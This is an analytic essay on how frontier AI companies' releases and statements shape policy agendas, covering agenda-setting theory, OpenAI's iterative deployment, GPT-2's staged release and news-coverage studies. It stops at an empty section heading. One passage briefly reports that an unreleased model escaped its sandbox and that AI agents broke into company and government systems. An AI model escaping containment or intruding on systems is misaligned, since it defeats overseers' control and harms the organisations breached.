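# How frontier AI developers shape the public policy agenda through their releases and public statements

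## How an issue reaches the policy agenda, and what an AI company can do about it

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot. Less than four months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, signed by AI researchers and company heads, calling for a six-month pause in work on more powerful models of the same kind. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed a law on AI, with separate rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, nineteen months before the launch, so the order of events does not show whether the launch changed what governments worked on.

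Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks. What these companies release, hold back or say in public may affect which AI issues get attention, an influence political scientists call agenda-setting. Getting attention for an issue does not guarantee that a policy will be adopted. A company could put AI safety before every parliament in Europe and still lose every vote on it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, counts adoption as a success only when officials select one policy idea among its competitors and formally make it public policy, a step that comes well after the issue first gets attention.

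Framing is influence over how people understand an issue once it has their attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the months after ChatGPT's release. Much of the coverage that followed the pause letter dealt with long-term risks, up to human extinction. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and her co-authors at the DAIR Institute responded with a statement calling for a focus on concrete, short-term risks, such as lost jobs, misinformation and biased systems. AI was on the agenda for both camps, but their framings point towards rather different laws. The line between agenda-setting and framing is not sharp. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research spread from the prominence of issues to their attributes, which moved it closer to the study of framing. The distinction is still useful because a launch may make an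 issue much more prominent while barely changing how people understand it.

### Public, media and government agendas

The public, media and government agendas are the sets of issues that citizens, news outlets and officials, respectively, treat as important at a given time. Researchers measure the public agenda with surveys and the media agenda by counting news stories. They can measure the government agenda by counting what officials talk about. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted how often disease outbreaks were mentioned from 1995 to 2020 in the *New York Times* and in the Congressional Record, which logs what members say on the floor of the US Congress.

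Bruinsma and colleagues collect findings that show influence running in several directions among the press, the public and officials, not only from the press to the public and then to officials. In Sweden, issues that got more coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time, but researchers found no such effect for issues low on the media agenda. US state legislators respond strongly to public opinion, but on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, Swedish voters followed the opinions of party representatives. British politicians and the national press influence each other, and in South Korean elections some of the power to set the agenda seems to have moved from news outlets to the public and to automated accounts. So if an issue gets more attention from the press, the public and officials after a launch, several routes could explain it, and the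 likely route depends on the country.

Politicians may also say little. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were actually about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in business 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10; the other four had authors from both companies and universities. The sample is small, most of the period predates ChatGPT, and "business" covers far more than frontier developers. Still, a company whose launch starts a national debate about AI should probably not expect to supply most of the commentary.

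### Press coverage and direct experience

The classic evidence that the press moves the public agenda comes from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet fully committed to a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The correlation between media emphasis and voter emphasis was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

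McCombs and Shaw also tested whether voters were just absorbing news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own party. This fits Bernard Cohen's 1963 remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

The correlations compare groups on only five main issues, and McCombs and Shaw made clear that this evidence does not prove that the press caused anything. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, but McCombs and Shaw replied that voters could observe those events only through the press. Few people take part in a presidential campaign, fewer meet a candidate, and what their neighbours tell them also comes mostly from the news.

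That answer does not apply to ChatGPT. A voter in 1968 could not try out a Nixon presidency before the election, but in December 2022 a voter could open a browser and ask the chatbot for a school essay, as could a member of parliament, a civil servant in an education ministry, or a newspaper editor. The main difference between a launch and a press campaign is that officials can test a product themselves. A press campaign reaches them through editors, who may not run the story, and officials then have to take somebody's word for what it contains.

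Under McCombs and Shaw's theory, a launch should raise public concern about AI roughly in proportion to its press coverage, and should do much less to change which side people take. A launch can also raise concern through people's own use of the product. This makes the effect of coverage harder to study, because when coverage and concern rise together after a launch, the product may have driven both. Trying a product also has limits as a way to learn about AI. An official who uses a chatbot for an hour will learn that it writes passable letters and sometimes makes things up, but will learn almost nothing about what a successor might do in ten years or what will happen to employment. On those questions, the official still has to rely on experts, journalists and the companies themselves.

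### Problems, proposals and politics

Public concern about an issue does not lead directly to a law. The political scientist John Kingdon described what happens in between as the meeting of three streams in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In DeLeo and colleagues' summary, the problem stream contains the items competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of the partisan composition of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When the streams meet, they open a policy window, which is a limited period when action is possible because a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a survey of research on the theory, describe the window as often fleeting. Most windows close unused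 because attention tends to move on before anybody can design a solution from scratch.

It therefore helps to have a proposal ready. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). He also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes to mean that their surroundings matter more than their actions. A frontier developer is an unusual case because it can create some of the opportunities it takes advantage of.

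On Kingdon's account, a launch affects the problem stream, but it does not produce a draft bill or change a parliamentary majority. Laws should therefore come soonest where a draft already existed, as in the EU, with mostly hearings and speeches elsewhere. If the same product reaches two countries in the same week and only one government legislates, differences in their proposals and politics probably explain why.

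Kingdon thought problems often need a push, which he called a focusing event, before officials notice them. It could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. ChatGPT easily fits this list, since officials who have used it have personal experience of it. DeLeo and colleagues call this definition imprecise and prefer the 1997 definition by Thomas Birkland, one of their co-authors. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

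ChatGPT passes some of these tests. Its launch on 30 November 2022 was sudden, and officials heard of it at about the same time as everybody else. Such launches were rare then but have since become routine, so later ones should have less effect on the policy agenda. ChatGPT fits the tests on harm less well. The launch revealed harms that might come rather than causing an immediate disaster, and those harms were spread over teachers, illustrators, office workers and anyone who reads things online, whereas an oil spill damages one coastline.

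A launch may at least draw attention even if it only loosely fits the classic definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that Covid-19 did not meet that definition either, because it built up slowly and experts had expected something like it, yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the national press. They also distinguish events from indicators, the statistics that track a problem over time, and add that indicators can act much like a focusing event when they accumulate fast enough. Before ChatGPT, AI progress had reached most legislators, if at all, through indicators such as scores on technical tests, whereas a launch ties that progress to a named product and a specific date.

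The effects of that attention are much less certain. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their policy area, and that interest groups often then try to expand or contain the issue. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill also led to new law, breaking a long deadlock in Congress and resulting in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings capture attention too but do not often lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to rival advocates flooding the debate with their own versions of the problem. Birkland's definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much force an event will have.

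According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, policy windows also tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after a one-off event. For AI, this complicates the point about rarity, because the first launch should get the most attention, but the third or fourth may do more to advance legislation, once officials have met the same problem several times.

### Issues that stay off the agenda

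Power can also keep issues off the agenda. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a person can exercise power openly, by taking part in a decision that goes against somebody else, or less visibly, by working to sustain values and procedures "that help him keep certain issues out of the public domain". In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the hidden kind nondecision-making and defined it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took an example from a study of a small American town, where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally decided everything unanimously, and that people without professional training held the leading posts.

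A model launch may draw attention to an issue that had been kept off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz would then expect those who benefit from the existing arrangement to resist openly and deliberately. A launch may instead fill the agenda with questions that are safe for the company. For instance, legislators might spend a year on how to label AI-written text and never hold a hearing on whether the company should have needed permission to release the model.

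Nondecisions are hard to detect because, by definition, they are things that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can observe the latent issue and the bias against it. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that they had failed to separate covert control from a general bias in the system, and that their approach did not help empirical work. His objection is strong here because, if legislators ignored an AI issue in 2023, it may be hard to tell whether developers crowded it out or it had no constituency.

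*Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* (Finger, 2019) partly addresses the problem by measuring agenda-setting power directly. For teachers' unions in the US states, measures of a union's ability to set the agenda were more strongly related to policy outcomes, and to stakeholders' perceptions of the union's influence, than measures of its engagement with legislators were. Teachers' unions are very different from AI companies, and these relationships don't establish the direction of causation. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat lobbying records as the full measure of a company's influence.

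### Launches, statements and terms of release

A frontier developer has three means of affecting the agenda without going near the text of a law.

A launch affects the policy agenda through people's use of the product and the press coverage that use attracts. The company chooses the product and the release date, but it has much less control over what people do with the product or how reporters cover it.

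Public communication includes blog posts, interviews, open letters, testimony and policy papers. It works better than a product launch for framing an issue and, unlike a launch, can put a proposal into Kingdon's policy stream. But it depends on press coverage and on an audience willing to believe a company with money at stake.

The terms of release settle who gets a model, when, and on what conditions. In an open release the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. In a staged release it puts out one model in steps, to more users or in larger versions, while watching for harm. In a withheld release it announces a model but refuses or restricts public access. OpenAI combined the last two in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator: it announced the model in February, held back the full version for fear of misuse, and released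 larger and larger versions until November. (Iterative deployment, which OpenAI has defended as a way to give society time to adapt, concerns the release of successive models and not the stages of one.)

The terms on which a company releases a model can affect the agenda because they may cost the company revenue. A company that turns customers away because it considers a model dangerous is easier to believe than one that only writes about the danger. But unless the company gives officials private access to a model it withholds, they cannot try it and must rely on the company's word, as they would with a press campaign.

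Lobbying on the text of a law is separate from agenda-setting. It targets particular clauses, usually after officials have taken up an issue, and much of it happens in private meetings. The two can overlap. A chief executive who tells a legislative committee that AI needs a licensing agency is both raising an issue and proposing what the law should contain. As a workable test, an act set the agenda if officials would not otherwise have taken up the subject, and it influenced the decision if they would otherwise have written a different rule. Both can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the industry instead of the public.

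### What the evidence has to show

A claim that a company changed policy by changing the agenda depends on the answers to three questions.

Determining whether attention rose requires a baseline from before the company acted. It also requires separate measures for the press, the public and officials, since one group's agenda can change without the others changing.

A rise in attention to AI may not be the result of what a company did. Interest may have been growing anyway, rivals launch products of their own, and an event like the pause letter can come within months of a launch and draw its own coverage. A jump in the first days after a release is much better evidence of the company's influence than a slow climb over the following year.

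To find out whether the attention changed policy, researchers can compare a law with the draft that existed before the launch. They can also use process tracing, which means following the recorded steps in between, such as amendments, minutes and the reasons officials gave at the time. ChatGPT cannot have caused a proposal that the European Commission made in April 2021, but it may have changed the content of the final law.

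## The argument that gradual release gives society time to prepare

OpenAI has said since 2023 that it wants its releases to give governments time to act. It made the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay published early that year, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In it, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argued that if such systems are coming, people should encounter a series of weaker ones first, so that the public and policymakers have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy "and to put regulation in place".

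OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, and defended it again in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Put together, the two texts make an argument with five premises:

1. Society has to get ready for AGI, because stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. Nobody can prepare well in the abstract. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and the best decisions depend on the path the technology takes.
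3. People and officials find out what AI does, and what they want from it, by using it.
4. Mistakes cost less while the systems are weak, so this learning should start early.
5. Progress is continuous, so experience with today's system helps to make the next one safe.

OpenAI concludes that a series of releases is better than a long silence followed by something very powerful.

The fifth premise is the main addition of 2025, and the argument depends heavily on it. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when its systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. If that happened, years of experience with chatbots might teach people very little about what came next. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

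The argument also covers two different benefits: OpenAI learns how people misuse its models, and society gets time to adapt. A company could learn a lot about misuse from a few thousand trusted testers. Getting AI onto the government agenda probably takes a much wider release, so that officials, reporters and voters come across the product themselves. Evidence that OpenAI's engineers learned from a launch therefore doesn't show that governments did too.

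OpenAI itself has supplied some evidence against the third premise. Three years after releasing ChatGPT, the company wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". The gap might well have been wider without any releases, but a launch may still put the current product's problems on the policy agenda and leave out those of its successors.

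OpenAI attached a condition to the policy from the start. In 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. It listed three harms that might shift the balance: empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race". Under the 2025 text, a change might mean limiting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI had developed while keeping the AI itself private. Neither text gives a test for deciding when the balance has shifted.

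### OpenAI's position in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this takes time. He added that this was not the company's only safety strategy. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

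Such a period came within four months. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run and test a system. The same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. In September it held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

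The escape is a problem for the argument, which assumes that a model starts to affect the outside world when it is released. This model had not been released, so no launch could have warned anyone about it, and outsiders learned of the danger from an accident. Iterative deployment prepares society for the models a company sells, which may be considerably less advanced than the ones it is testing.

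Altman kept defending gradual release after OpenAI's agents broke into several companies' systems and into government systems in 2026. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, he called these incidents part of a learning process. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on the newspaper's coverage, says he named iterative deployment as OpenAI's strategy and argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality.

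Twelve days later he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a stricter proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

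The November proposal allows iterative deployment below each threshold. At the threshold itself, it requires evidence of safety before the next step, rather than relying on that step to produce the evidence.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

Altman credits GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in coherent prose for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

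OpenAI kept back the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version of the model with less than a tenth of the parameters. The company feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to give AI researchers time to discuss when they should and shouldn't publish.

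OpenAI also made policy proposals when it announced the withheld model, three years before ChatGPT. It asked governments to consider monitoring the spread and capabilities of AI more systematically, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might want penalties for misuse.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, and the rest of GPT-2 came out in steps:

| Date (2019) | Approximate size of the version released | Other access |
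|---|---|---|
| February | 120 million parameters | Selected news outlets could try a demo |
| May | 350 million | Partners in AI and security research got the two larger versions |
| August | 770 million | |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its staged release, describes the pauses between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

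In November OpenAI published the full model along with some results. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 770-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 350-million-parameter version. OpenAI gave the full model's only slightly higher score than the 770-million version as a reason for releasing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

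That last finding is weaker than it sounds. GPT-2's text may have been too poor to make misuse worthwhile, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The final stage also revealed little that was new, since other developers had released larger models after August.

### What observers made of GPT-2

Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model split by profession. According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), researchers in language processing were mostly hostile in the first days. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Many also thought that withholding it damaged academic openness, because nobody could check the work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing that AI research can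 continue sustainably only if researchers consider how people will misuse what they release.

In a look back at 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled that people who worked on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if this particular model was not especially risky. CSET called it the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of the year.

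Other developers faced the same choice within months. Several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and others. The AI company Hugging Face built a conversational demo on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version, according to OpenAI's account of the first six months. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI also testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text.

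This suggests that withholding a release can set an agenda among specialists. The evidence that this agenda reached governments is much weaker. It consists of one appearance before Congress, on a subject that faked videos had already made prominent. Researchers discussed the issue without reaching agreement, and CSET noted that 2019 ended without firm norms on publication.

### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

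In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as the product of a mistaken theory that AGI would arrive all at once. It wrote that a developer who expects this can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version of the passage that used the harsher word "disproportionate".

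Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused his former employer of rewriting history. In replies quoted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He also said that none of this had assumed AGI would come suddenly.

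The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified withholding the model by citing spam, fake news and impersonation, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. But his account oversimplifies the timing. OpenAI promised in February only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and did not announce a series of stages until May. Staged release also differs slightly from iterative deployment, though the reasoning behind the two is similar.

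Brundage was more worried about future releases than about GPT-2. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". If that became the rule, releases would still put issues on the agenda, but OpenAI would have given itself a reason to ignore most of what people then said about those issues.

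In his April 2026 essay, Altman still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he also wrote that it had led the company to discover iterative deployment. He and Brundage now more or less agree on where the policy came from. They still disagree about whether the absence of harm shows that a precaution was a mistake. The GPT-2 case can't resolve that disagreement, because nobody knows what an immediate full release would have done.

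### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view and not necessarily the institute's, disputes OpenAI's argument that developers should build, deploy and learn because nobody knows how AI will turn out. The response argues that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to avoid it, and that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that may kill the experimenters. It compares OpenAI's language with that of a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which used gaps in the science to play down a product's dangers.

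OpenAI's reply, as far as its texts contain one, is that waiting does not produce the knowledge. It does not believe theory alone can predict the problems of aligning AI (getting a system to act on human intentions), and it says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Its experience with GPT-2 gives this argument some support, since in 2019 it learned how convincing the model's text was by having people read it.

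But the reply works for systems whose failures people can survive and correct. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it deploys weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, conceding that such scenarios may exist. In 2025 it described lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones. The disagreement is about whether there is a level of capability at which people could not recover from the first serious failure, and whether developers would recognise that level before they reached it. The MIRI author thinks nobody knows where it is.

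OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critic on the burden of proof. Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. A rule that a developer must show its safeguards before each threshold is at least similar in form to what the MIRI author asked for, though MIRI's response also called on AI companies to stop racing to build superintelligence.

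### Large jumps between releases

Another objection is that gradual release is good but OpenAI may not practise it. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. If a new system differs greatly from anything the company has deployed before, experience with the old system is a poor guide to the new one, and officials who have just caught up have to start again.

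OpenAI answers that AI models have grown steadily more useful over the years, so the world has met the technology in increments. The MIRI author replies that continuous progress can still be fast, following a smooth and predictable curve that is also very steep. OpenAI expects the transformation to begin within a few years and to leave the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. Smooth progress at that pace is little help to a parliament that needs three years to pass a law.

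The GPT-2 figures show roughly what small steps look like. OpenAI had four sizes of one model, so it could measure how much more convincing each was before releasing the next. A company has less control over the size of the step between successive models, because that depends on what the research produces. It can still widen access gradually, for example by giving a new model to a few hundred organisations first. Nolan pointed out that the 2025 text did not mention staged deployment, another name for staged release.

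Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to a further cost, that the public may meet harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". (Whether a company has any right to prepare society in this way is a separate question, which comes up later.)

### ChatGPT and the race

The racing objection is the most damaging to the claim that gradual release gives society time to prepare. A launch alerts rivals and investors as well as governments, and the rivals and investors may respond faster than governments do.

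Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions* with CSET in October 2023. The report says that ChatGPT's success made competitors so anxious about falling behind that they tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews, and that Google created a fast track for approving products. It contrasts this with Anthropic, which delayed the release of Claude, a comparable chatbot. Explaining the delay in March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

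Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, so the delay is good evidence that at least one developer took the danger of a race seriously. It is weaker evidence that the delay helped. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the end of the year, so Anthropic's restraint can have postponed the rush by only some months. And since Anthropic explained the decision only afterwards, governments had no particular reason to use those months. Keeping quiet about a model avoids provoking rivals, but it also does nothing to put AI on anybody's agenda. (With Claude Mythos in 2026, Anthropic held a model back and said so.)

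A defender of OpenAI can say that another company would soon have started the race anyway, since Anthropic had a chatbot and Google was working on its own. OpenAI has never dismissed the objection about a race, and in 2023 it named an unsafe race as something that could change its plans. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported that by November 2026 Altman was calling the "race dynamic" a bad thing and urging more caution. He said this about a competitor on the day before its expected stock market debut, so the remark was not entirely disinterested. Still, OpenAI now asks for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which amounts to admitting that one company cannot make the transition gradual by itself.

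### An illustration of preparation time

Preparation time here means the time between when government starts serious work on a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widespread. A launch can make both happen earlier. If government starts *g* months earlier and the capability becomes widespread *d* months earlier, preparation time changes by *g* − *d* months, so the dispute about racing comes down to whether *g* is larger than *d*.

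The numbers below are invented, to show how this works. Months count from an arbitrary starting point.

| | No launch | Launch that speeds up rivals a little | Launch that speeds up rivals a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government starts serious work | Month 24 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Capability becomes widespread | Month 48 | Month 42 | Month 24 |
| Preparation time | 24 months | 36 months | 18 months |

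In both launch scenarios, the government starts preparing 18 months sooner. Society gains 12 months of preparation if the capability arrives 6 months sooner, but loses 6 months if it arrives 24 months sooner. Evidence that a launch got governments' attention earlier therefore can't show on its own that the launch gave them more time.

Nobody appears to have measured *g* or *d*, and neither OpenAI nor the critics discussed here offer estimates. The government's start date is easier to establish because bills, budgets and new agencies leave records, although people will disagree about what counts as serious work. The European Commission had proposed its AI law before ChatGPT existed, so that launch could not have brought the proposal forward. But *g* is the difference between the actual start date and the date the government would have started without the launch, and no record contains the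 second date. Measuring *d* requires the same kind of comparison, and is harder still because many of the capabilities in question are not yet widespread. Google's fast track for approvals shows that a rival hurried a product out, but not how many months sooner anyone will be able to automate a serious cyberattack.

The defence that somebody else would have launched soon anyway limits both the blame a developer bears for acceleration and the credit it can take for getting governments' attention earlier. Suppose a rival would have released an equally striking chatbot six months after ChatGPT, with the same effect on governments and competitors. OpenAI would then be responsible for at most about six months of acceleration and six months of earlier government attention.

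Some months of preparation are also more valuable than others. Officials who started in 2019 with GPT-2 would reasonably have spent their time on fake news and spam, but would have learned little about agents that break out of a test environment. A month of work close to the danger, with a system that resembles the dangerous one, may be worth several early months. This supports OpenAI's view that people learn from real systems, but it also means that if a launch brings the dangerous systems closer, the most valuable months are lost first.

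## Attention before and after a launch: news, parliaments and opinion polls

Researchers can estimate how much attention AI would have had if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. In a before-and-after study, they count news articles, for example, over a period before the launch and work out the trend. They then project that trend past the launch date and compare it with the actual count. The difference may be due to the launch or to anything else that happened in the same months.

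### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper archive contains 40 articles about AI for November 2022, and that the count has been rising by one a month. If that trend continued, the archive would contain 52 for November 2023. It actually contains 120, which leaves 68 unexplained by the trend. Subtracting 40 from 120 without accounting for the trend would attribute 80 of the articles to ChatGPT.

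The result depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If coverage had been doubling every year, the projection would be 80 articles and only 40 would be unexplained.

ChatGPT can't claim all 68 articles either. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. Counts for the months in between show how much of the rise came before those two events:

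| Month | Trend predicts | Articles in the archive | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| February 2023 | 43 | 75 | 32 |
| March 2023 (GPT-4 and the letter) | 44 | 110 | 66 |
| November 2023 | 52 | 120 | 68 |

The gap was already 32 articles in February, and it grew by another 34 in March. The part of that growth due to GPT-4, also an OpenAI launch, supports the claim that the company's releases raise attention, but not the claim that ChatGPT did. The part due to the letter is harder to classify, because its signatories might not have written it without the recent launches. In that case, some of its coverage is an indirect effect of those launches.

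Counting articles can't settle this. Reading them and sorting them by the event they report would help, as would comparing coverage of AI with coverage of another technology, such as quantum computing. If coverage of quantum computing also tripled over the same year, newspapers were probably just printing more about technology.

### News coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, more than sixfold, although they describe the rise as tenfold in their abstract. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so a good part of the new coverage was about AI more generally.

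Ryazanov and his co-authors compared average news coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch, without projecting the earlier trend forward. Two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, had entered public testing in July 2022, so coverage was already growing before ChatGPT. A sixfold increase is probably too large for any earlier trend to explain, but the exact figure is uncertain. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so inflate the later count. Their second period runs to the end of May 2023, so it also includes the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. They do not claim that the launch caused the changes.

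The share of articles with some language of danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific uses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. So framing changed along with the amount of coverage, although the pause letter, itself a warning, may account for some of that.

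Weekly counts make it easier to match a rise in coverage to an event. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorted by topic 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Articles about companies' technology spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with AI on 7 February. Articles about regulation and security spiked in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of large technology companies on 4 May. In this sample, the spike in news about regulation followed a political event rather than a product launch.

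The response also varied by country. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Canada (35% of articles) and the United Kingdom (31%). In India, 38% of articles were about companies' technology, and in the United States the largest topic was business. The same products had reached all of these countries, so editors and local politics must have strongly influenced which AI issues got attention.

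The data have two weaknesses for judging a launch's effect on news coverage. Xian and colleagues searched for the names of particular models, including ChatGPT, so their count was bound to jump when ChatGPT launched, whatever was happening to coverage of AI as a whole. About an eighth of their articles also came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. An increase in those articles reflects more publicity by companies rather than more interest from journalists.

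### How long the coverage lasted

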